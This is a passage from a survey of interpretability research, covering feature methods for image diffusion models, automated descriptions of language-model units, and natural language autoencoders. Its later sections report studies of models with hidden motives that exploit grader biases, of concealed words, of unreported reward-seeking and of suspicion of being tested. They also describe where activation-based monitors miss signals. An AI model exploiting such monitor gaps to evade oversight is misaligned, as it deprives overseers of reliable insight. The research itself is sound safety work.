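*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes three main parts of a text-to-image diffusion model. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a denoiser repeatedly removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result to full size. The work below mostly looks for features in the denoiser.

Older versions of Stable Diffusion run the denoiser about 50 times per picture, so a feature can appear, fade or change its role along the way. The denoiser also contains attention layers, which let each position draw on information from every other position and from the words of the prompt. A feature in one corner may therefore depend on something in the opposite corner, or on a single word. To study the prompt's effect, researchers can start from the same noise with two slightly different prompts and see which features differ.

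### Switching features in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of many steps by using SDXL Turbo, which can make a picture in one. The researchers picked four of the eleven blocks that take in the prompt through attention, choosing those whose removal changed pictures most, and trained autoencoders on what each block adds to the picture's representation. Each of the 1.5 million training prompts gave a 16 × 16 grid of positions, with one list of numbers per position, for a total of 384 million lists per block. Each autoencoder in the main tests had 5,120 features, of which at most 160 could be active at one position.

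The researchers switch a feature on by adding its direction to the block's output at chosen positions, and switch it off by subtracting the direction. In a picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, subtracting one feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and subtracting another removed the umbrellas. These effects matched what the researchers expected from the pictures that activated each feature most, so the labels passed a causal test.

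Features in the middle block were active at places as specific as the lower right of a face, but changing these features had very subtle effects. Surkov and colleagues could not say clearly what this block does.

They also built a larger test from 296 pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. A program marked the animal in both pictures. Then, as the model generated the bunny picture again, the program added the features most typical of the pig and subtracted those most typical of the bunny. The researchers measured how well the result matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original picture. For eight of nine kinds of edit, changing features gave a better trade-off between the two than changing the block's 51,200 individual neurons or copying over all of its activity. The exception was deleting an object, because the object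 often just moved to another part of the picture.

Copying all the activity was still highly effective, and the feature edits approached its effect as they transferred more features. Features therefore seem to give finer control over how much of the pig to transfer, but not a stronger effect.

Without further training, the autoencoders also worked on SDXL Turbo's four-step process and on the ordinary SDXL model, which needs 20 or more steps. SDXL needed one adjustment. At each step it runs the denoiser both with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, so a feature added to both runs largely cancels out. A feature for tiger stripes had no visible effect until the researchers added it only to the run with the prompt. Subtracting it from the run without the prompt worked best.

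### A larger model with mostly dead features

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that the standard method for training an autoencoder failed on FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters. More than 99% of the autoencoder's features were dead (almost never active). A few dozen directions contained most of the variation in the layer's activity, and the autoencoder captured little else. Rescaling the activity so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

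A language model that accepts images labelled the features automatically. It described each feature from the pictures that activated it most, with the active regions painted blue, and then judged whether other pictures fitted the description. By this measure, features were generally easier to describe than single neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well.

The score doesn't measure some important differences between features. A second method, which builds its list from actual samples of the layer's activity, scored about as well as the autoencoder. On inspection, its features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. Object features would probably be more useful to someone who wants to edit a picture.

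Shabalin and colleagues tested some features by intervention, but they give examples rather than success rates. A feature for anime style changed the output for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering worked when they applied it to the first five of seven steps, but applying it to all seven produced visible artifacts. Subtracting features removed only small details. A correct label is therefore a weak guide to what a feature can do in an unrelated picture.

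### Following a feature through the steps

Reusing one list of features at every step does not show when something entered the picture. Most of the activity at one step carries over from the step before, so a feature for grass may stay active long after the grass's position is settled. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) remove the carried-over part by predicting the activity at each step from the previous one. They then train the autoencoder on the difference between the actual and predicted activity. If a number runs 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 over five steps and the prediction is always "no change", the differences are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, and the 4 marks the step where the number changed.

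The experiment used six snapshots from a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a fitted linear prediction instead of assuming no change between snapshots. In the resulting autoencoder, 64% of the features were concentrated on one transition between snapshots, compared with 4% in an autoencoder trained on the raw activity.

To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then tried to identify that point using only when the five features that changed most act. This gave the right point in 60% of 1,160 cases, while the autoencoder trained on raw activity got 25%, the same as guessing. However, their method reconstructs the raw activity less well (47% of the variance, against 58%).

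Switching the prompt intervenes on the input rather than on the features. Yeung and colleagues also used their features to steer pictures, and these features worked about as well as those from other designs. They acknowledge that what a given feature means and what it causes are still open questions.

### Making pictures that excite a feature

Building a picture that activates a feature as strongly as possible can help people guess the feature's meaning. Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted this older technique to diffusion models. They started with a picture made by steering with the feature, then adjusted its compressed version 100 times, each time in the direction that raised the feature's activity. Before each adjustment, they added the amount of noise normally present at the denoising step they were studying. They also penalised values outside the decoder's normal range. Without the steered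 starting picture, the process produced only noise.

The clearest case was a feature whose most activating pictures had no object or texture in common. The optimised pictures all showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the most activating pictures turned out to share that composition. For another feature, the optimised pictures showed a human figure at two of the three steps tested.

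Steering did not confirm that these features cause what their labels describe. Steering with the diagonal feature produced grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal, and steering with the human feature produced mostly plain grey-blue pictures. The optimised pictures are also extreme. In one of them, the diagonal feature reached an activity of 10.6, while its normal maximum is 3 to 4. The study covers one layer of one model, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

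### Starting from the names

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a named concept, such as smiling, whereas the methods above find features first and then look for names. It trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on a diffusion model of faces. For each concept, it then trains a mapping from those features to a change in the model's activity, using 1,000 photographs and a separate network that judges whether the edited picture fits the concept's description. It assigns to the concept the feature with the largest weight in the mapping.

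They measure an edit's precision by dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in the others. A score of 1 means that the edit changed the other attributes as much as the one it was aimed at. They also tested how well a simple classifier could recognise the attribute from the top feature alone, and from the top 16:

| Attribute | Precision of the edit | Best of five other editing methods | Recognised from one feature | Recognised from 16 features |
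|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 67% | 99% |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 76% | 93% |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 66% | 86% |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 68% | 94% |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 68% | 82% |

The edits come from just 32 photographs and the scores vary a lot, so only the lead on smiling looks too large to be easily explained by chance. Even the best available edit for a big nose changed the other attributes about as much as the nose.

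A single feature was a poor detector of smiling, given that guessing would be right half the time. Smiling evidently involves many features, just as it involved many units. But strong edits with several features were less precise than edits with one, which suggests that each added feature also contained something besides the smile.

The intervention is also weaker evidence about the feature than it seems. The change that He and colleagues add to the activity comes from the trained mapping, which had already learned to produce smiles, not from the feature's own direction in the autoencoder. A successful edit shows that the mapping works, but a different feature might have served as its input almost as well.

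### Tracing paths between features

Explaining why a generator makes a stop sign red when the prompt asks for a white one takes more than knowing that it has a feature for red. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces which earlier features activate later ones. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a sublayer's output from its input. Transcoders capture what the sublayer does to the features, so a program can follow the features' influence through the sublayer.

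The researchers trained 32 transcoders for a fast version of FLUX.1 that generates pictures in four steps, with one for text and one for image in each of 16 layers. For a given picture, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each earlier feature contributes its activity times a weight to the target feature, and these contributions add up. Suppose features for "stop sign" contribute +6 to the red feature and features for "white" contribute −4. The total is +2, so the net effect favors red. Computing a graph of these contributions for a single target takes about 40 minutes on a powerful graphics card.

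In graphs for 20 targets, the prompt lost influence as the picture formed. Features and inputs on the text side accounted for 89.9% of the contributions at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

The graphs also included features that a search for a concept's most active features would miss. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", these included features for related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing them kept the bat's shape but made it unrecognizable as a baseball bat in 87.5% of pictures, often leaving a plain wooden stick. Suppressing the features for the words "baseball bat" had this effect in 27.1% of pictures, and more often replaced or removed the object.

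Another graph contained a feature that is active for the word "dog" and suppresses cats. In pictures of dogs, reversing this feature never produced a cat, suppressing the dog features produced one in 2.8% of pictures, and doing both produced one in 36.1%. The combined edit also used different strengths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cat-suppressing feature.

For the colour problem, Mazur and colleagues always suppressed the red feature and varied how they chose three others to suppress with it. They used eight prompts that ask for an unusual colour, with 30 pictures each, and an annotator who did not know which method had produced which picture:

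| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red and the three most specific to the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red and the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's choice of features did better on colour than features that are often active together with red, but the difference is not statistically significant. The graph's choice also destroyed fewer objects. For a blue strawberry, it destroyed the object in all 30 pictures, perhaps because a strawberry without red is hard to recognise. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where a language model that accepts images judged the results, the graph's choice destroyed a third of the objects.

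This is the most thorough causal testing of features in a diffusion model so far, with ten experiments labelled blind. But the researchers chose what to test after browsing about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so the successes don't show how often a randomly chosen graph would lead to a useful edit.

### How much the list of features leaves out

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the activity it misses has no label. In the pruned graphs for image features, named features accounted for 46% of the target's activity, and error terms, which represent the missed activity, accounted for 30%. For text features, the named share was 84%. Surkov and colleagues keep these errors out of their interventions by adding a feature's direction to the original activity instead of to the reconstruction, but the list of features remains incomplete.

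A longer list of features reduces the error. When He and colleagues increased theirs from 16 to 512 times the number of channels, the average squared error fell from 0.093 to 0.006. But the longest list has 262,144 features, and someone has to find out what they mean. The list also has no natural length, so the number of concepts a model appears to have depends partly on the length the researchers chose.

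Two ordinary autoencoders that start from different random numbers may learn noticeably different features from the same data. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by requiring every feature to be a weighted average of real activity.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond the Black Box* that, without a theoretical guarantee, people may read their own ideas into the learned features. They prove that these features match the true concepts behind the data if those concepts form a sufficiently simple causal hierarchy and certain other conditions hold. It is hard to check whether photographs meet these conditions, so intervention remains the more practical test.

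### Concepts that a generator leaves out

A generator can lack a feature for an object because it never draws that object. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) looked for such omissions by segmenting the training photographs and the generated pictures and comparing how much area each kind of object covered. A generator of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. No single picture would reveal this, since an empty square in front of a church looks normal.

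The method also searched, as in photo editing, for internal activity that would make the generator reproduce an individual photograph. Objects missing from the closest reproduction were ones the generator could not draw. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the main finding was that GANs tend to omit whole classes of object instead of drawing them badly.

Segmentation can find only the omissions on its list of objects. Bohacek and colleagues replaced the list with 32,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on the activity of DINOv2, a network that analyses images, and not on the generators themselves. They took 10,000 photographs with captions and gave the captions to four diffusion models. For each feature they then calculated

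δ = p′ / (p + p′)

where p and p′ are estimates, based on the feature's activity, of how probable the concept is in the photographs and in the generated pictures. A δ of 0.5 means the two are equal. Below 0.1, which is a ratio of at most one to nine, the researchers call the concept suppressed, and above 0.9 they call it exaggerated.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Some gaps appeared in only one model, such as Kandinsky's failure to draw pans. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but only 0.46 with Kandinsky's and 0.41 with PixArt's. All four models had learned from the same collection of images, so these differences suggest that the gaps come partly from how each model was built and trained. Concepts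 that were rare in the photographs tended to have the largest errors.

The study compares outputs and does not intervene in any generator, so it can't show whether a model is unable to draw something or just doesn't draw it for these captions. Bohacek and colleagues point out that some captions were vague or wrong. If a caption doesn't mention a bird feeder, leaving it out is not a mistake. The search from 2019 would help separate these cases. If some internal activity makes the model draw a document with clean white margins, the model is able to draw them and the problem is in how it responds to the prompt.

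## Describing the units of language models in words

A segmentation network can mark which pixels of a picture belong to a table, but no comparable map shows which tokens of a text belong to a legal threat or a polite refusal. A unit in a language model gives one number per token, and to describe it, someone has to read the passages that activate it and suggest what they have in common. Since 2023, other language models have done most of this reading.

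### Describe, predict, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the units of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Their method has four steps:

1. A program finds passages that activate the unit strongly and records its activity at every token.
2. GPT-4 reads the passages and the numbers, and writes a short description of what activates the unit.
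3. GPT-4, working from the description alone, predicts the unit's activity at each token of a passage.
4. The program compares the predictions with the real activity. A common measure is their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a unit as "names of months", and the test passage is "Rain fell in May and June":

| | Rain | fell | in | May | and | June |
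|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.93 on the first passage but falls to −0.2 on "We met in Paris last June", where the description predicts activity only at "June" and the real activity is 8 at "Paris" and zero elsewhere. The unit was active for whatever came after "in", and the first passage happened to have only months there.

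This is a teaching experiment with a machine as the learner. The description is the lesson and the score is a kind of fidelity, although the learner predicts one unit's activity rather than the model's output. The two copies of GPT-4 were not trained together on the task, so they could not develop a private code like the one in Milli and colleagues' joint training. They may still share associations that people do not have, like the machine-only synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues found.

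OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 units. Just over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the units responded to them.

A score may be low because GPT-4 missed the pattern or applied a good description badly, or because the unit is polysemantic and has no short description.

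### New text and causal role

A description's high score can also mislead, because it mainly reflects the passages that activate the unit most strongly. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they describe only a correlation.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested this on the GPT-2 descriptions in two ways. The first test treated each description as a claim that the unit is active for all texts that refer to a concept and no others. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates.

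The second test treated the description as a causal claim. If a unit carries the concept of a year, changing its activity should change what the model writes about the year. Changing the units' activity had little or no such effect. The units may still matter in ways that their descriptions leave out. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that is active at full stops, which might cause later layers to capitalize the next word or might help to count sentences. "Full stops" would perfectly describe its activity in either case.

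### From units to features

Researchers have since applied the same procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source program for this and five new ways to score the descriptions. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. That is less than a tenth of a cent per feature, so cost is no longer the main obstacle.

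The features themselves can be the problem. Even if every passage that activates a feature contains a harmful request, many other harmful requests may not activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure how often a feature is active on new texts that resemble its known examples. They show a language model 15 of these examples, have it write ten similar texts, and count how many activate the feature. For a watermelon feature, the new texts might mention a watermelon sorbet or an eating contest.

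The texts are written directly from examples, without a description, so that a failure to activate the feature points to a problem with the feature itself. If the texts were written from a description, the description could also be at fault.

Most of the features tested did well in an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an excellent description score (at least 0.9), 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. People who did not know where the texts came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, close to the 83% for texts that had activated it, so the failures seem genuine.

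Tian and colleagues conclude that many readable features have poor sensitivity, though they found it in only 82 of 1,347 features, or 6%. The true share may be higher, because they had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled. Some were too rare to provide 15 examples, and others stopped responding when the program shortened their examples. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" has taken over some of its cases. A monitor that tracked only the general feature would miss those cases.

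A readable feature may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models cannot write a sentence, yet automated description scores were similar to those for trained models. This is likely because a random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input text, which is full of recurring words and topics. An autoencoder can recover some of those patterns whether or not the network uses them. A good description score is therefore weak evidence about what training produced, although this result does not make the features of trained models worthless. Random networks are a useful control for description scores, just as random units are for ablation.

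There is also no single correct list of features to describe. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same activity. The larger ones contained some features that the smaller ones had missed entirely. The researchers also used another autoencoder to break down the features of a large one, and many turned out to be combinations. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

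### Translating activity into text

Newer tools have a language model describe a layer's activity directly, without the list of features. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activity. The training data comes from cases where the researchers already know the answer, for instance because they prompted the target model to talk about quantum mechanics. Such models are also called activation oracles.

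Researchers can only train an oracle on things they already know how to label, and its answers may depend on how the question is worded. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about making a brand name memorable.

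Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that both start as copies of the target model:

- The verbalizer receives a layer's activity h at a single token, inserted where the network would normally receive a word, and writes a few short pieces of text.
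- The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activity.

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce the average squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the real and reconstructed activity. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs words, which cannot vary smoothly, so it learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

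The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average error to the error from always guessing the average activity. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The two networks could also develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a language model would need to keep track of at a given point in a text. They then used a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their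 parts or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Simpler tools produce a list of words instead of sentences. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses one fixed linear calculation per layer to read out concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from a version that discards the groups of positions with the poorest readouts. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A fixed linear calculation has less capacity than a language model to produce a made-up explanation, but its output also doesn't show how the listed words are related.

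### Editing the description

Researchers can use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. The description of the model's activity at the end of that line, before the model had written anything, already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activity. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" as the new rhyme. Replacing the model's activity entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model, so the description captured only part of what determines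 the rhyme.

Adding "mouse" to the activity may just make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to name an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of the model's activity at a single token, odd answers became much more common, although the edit contained nothing about odd numbers. The effect was fragile and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

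*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) accepts that the edited state influences the answer but disputes what the state represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a belief about the reward. The paper argues that it could equally represent the instructions themselves or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that each would respond to the edit in the same way.

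### Good reconstruction from a false description

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that a text can identify a state without describing it correctly. Suppose the verbalizer outputs the name of a particular Korean king whenever a passage is about the Joseon dynasty, and the reconstructor has learned to produce activity typical of such passages from that name. The reconstruction will be good even when the passage never mentions the king.

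Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often made false claims like this, inventing details of the text the target model was reading. Further training did not change how often this happened by much. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

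All these checks concern the input text, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are the reason for building the tool, but they are harder to check. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and look for other evidence before relying on them. Sometimes a description only has to suggest where to look. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly called the user a Russian speaker well before the answer began. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

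Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the best evidence that descriptions can become less useful while reconstruction improves. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them on information an auditor might want. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, some kept rising, but descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved a mathematics problem and about when the author of a passage was writing, even though reconstruction was still improving. The verbalizer may have been replacing such information with details that help reconstruction more, such as quotations from the text.

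They also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, using another language model to judge them. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but only when used as a short final stage of training. When the reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective. A description usually fits many possible states, but the standard reward depends only on the single best guess. For example, one description might fit states of exactly −1 or +1, equally often, and another might fit states that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For both, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues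 instead reward the verbalizer for conveying the whole range of states that fit. In three families of open models, this kept the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of false claims.

### Knowledge the model does not report

These tools can find information that a model encodes but does not output. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for a blog author's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions may help less as models improve.

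*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained to conceal a particular word, subtracting the original model's activations from theirs. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included an invented academic paper on 52 supposed biases of the systems that grade language models, and it had learned to exploit most of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Another AI system, the auditor, had to discover the motive behind these habits. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors that could read the descriptions but not the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

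This is a real improvement, but the failure rate is still at least 85%. The researchers also chose the layer using an earlier study that had found a relevant feature there. With an autoencoder at a later layer, the descriptions covered individual habits but not the motive that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

Anthropic also uses the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. It found such signs in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. A case counts if the description for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentions a test. If the mentions were independent, a rate of about one in 170 tokens would be enough to produce the 26%, so the figure is useful for comparing situations but not for estimating how strongly the model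 suspects a test. Šekrst and Geld add that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same difference.

Descriptions seem to be less useful for predicting what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen questions with a misleading hint and asked whether the hint had caused its wrong answer. Scores on this test improved early in training and then stopped improving, whatever changes they made to the method. They cite another study in which several tools of this kind, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The model's activity at one moment may not contain much information about what it would do in other circumstances.

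### From full explanation to monitoring

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Doing this completely has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

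This is partly because reading what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Translating internal activity into text has proved tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on it. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

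A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. To reduce the work, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activity over many tokens. This made it easier to detect that a model was inventing records, since the signs persisted through the whole invented passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up at only a few tokens. Describing only a random sample of tokens has the same weakness. When Opus 4.6 was given an opportunity to blackmail an engineer in a test, its suspicion that it was being tested showed up less often in the descriptions of 50 random tokens than in its own writing. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

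## Whether seeing the parts helps people understand

People may not understand a model any better even when a label fits a unit well and switching the unit off removes the matching object. To find out what people gain from seeing a model's parts, researchers have to test them. They have mostly done this by asking people to guess what will activate a unit or to reproduce a picture using a generator's controls.

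### Guessing what activates a unit

The experiments on units all used image classifiers. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine pictures that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example pictures were either photographs or synthetic images a program built to activate the unit strongly.

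People were right 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthetic images, and about half the time with no examples. Experts did no better than other people. With only one strongly activating picture as an example, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

Seeing examples of what a unit responds to helped people predict its activity only slightly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), and synthetic images helped about as much as photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covered a square of a photograph in one of two places and asked people which version would activate the unit more. People were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. Synthetic images were expected to help more because they should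 contain only what causes the unit's activity. A photograph of a dog's eye nearly always includes the rest of its face, so photographs may not show which of the two the unit responds to.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test with 174 people and a newer way of making synthetic images. The kind of image did affect how often people were right. But the units already had a clear meaning, because they came from the output layer, where each unit stands for one of the classifier's labels.

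Easy trials can also make people's understanding look better than it is. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine classifiers with more than 1,900 online workers. People chose between photographs that activated a unit most and least in a huge collection. With photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time, and units in newer and larger classifiers were no easier to predict than those in the old one that Borowski and colleagues had used. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the classifiers with slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing.

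People had apparently learned what activates a unit most strongly but little about its ordinary activity. This may be partly because the example pictures were just as extreme in the harder trials as in the easy ones. Moderate examples might help, since in machine teaching the best examples for teaching a boundary lie just either side of it, but none of these experiments tried them.

The task would need a small change for a generator, because its units are active before the picture exists. People could look at two generated pictures and guess which one the generator made when a given unit was more active.

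### Disentangled controls

The numbers in a generator's latent vector are also parts, and people can adjust them from outside. A model is disentangled if each number controls one thing that varies in the data, such as an object's size or its horizontal position. Suppose instead that raising one number moves a shape up and to the right, and raising another moves it down and to the right. Together they can put the shape anywhere, but a user who wants to move it straight to the right has to work out how much to change each.

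Researchers score disentanglement by comparing a model's latent numbers with the true factors behind the data. One common score is the mutual information gap,

(I₁ − I₂) / H

averaged over the factors. H is the uncertainty about a factor such as horizontal position. I₁ is how much of that uncertainty the most informative latent number removes, and I₂ is how much the second most informative one removes. If the uncertainty is 5 bits and the two numbers remove 4 bits and 1 bit, the gap is 0.6. For the diagonal sliders it would be about zero, because both are equally informative about horizontal position.

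Such scores require the true factors, which researchers usually know only if they made the data themselves. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, also knew of no work that had compared the scores with what people find understandable. They designed a task that allows this comparison and works on real data.

### Reproducing a target with sliders

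In interactive reconstruction, a user sees two outputs of the same model and has a control, usually a slider, for each latent number. The goal is to move the controls until one output matches the other. A percentage on the screen shows how closely they agree. The researchers used three datasets:

- dSprites contains small black-and-white images of a single shape. The true factors are its shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position.
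- Sinelines contains curves that add a straight line to a wave, x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅). The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's size, frequency and phase.
- MNIST contains handwritten digits, whose true factors nobody knows.

For the first two datasets, the researchers built a ground-truth model that takes the true factors as its inputs. They compared it with an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses each item into five numbers but isn't trained to make each number meaningful. They also tested a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training keeps the numbers close to a simple random distribution and tends to separate some of the factors.

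The digits have no ground-truth model, so the researchers added three models designed more directly for disentanglement. A β-TCVAE learns to make its latent numbers statistically independent. InfoGAN, a GAN, is designed to separate the digit from the handwriting style without labels. A semi-supervised β-TCVAE uses labels during training so that one control selects the digit.

For each of the first two datasets, 15 online workers tried all three models. For the digits, a separate group of 15 tried each model. The researchers recorded the share of questions people solved, the time they took, how far they moved the sliders and how difficult they found the task. They also added up the mismatch between the two outputs over each attempt. This total is lower for someone who goes straight to the answer.

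| Data | Model | Mutual information gap | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
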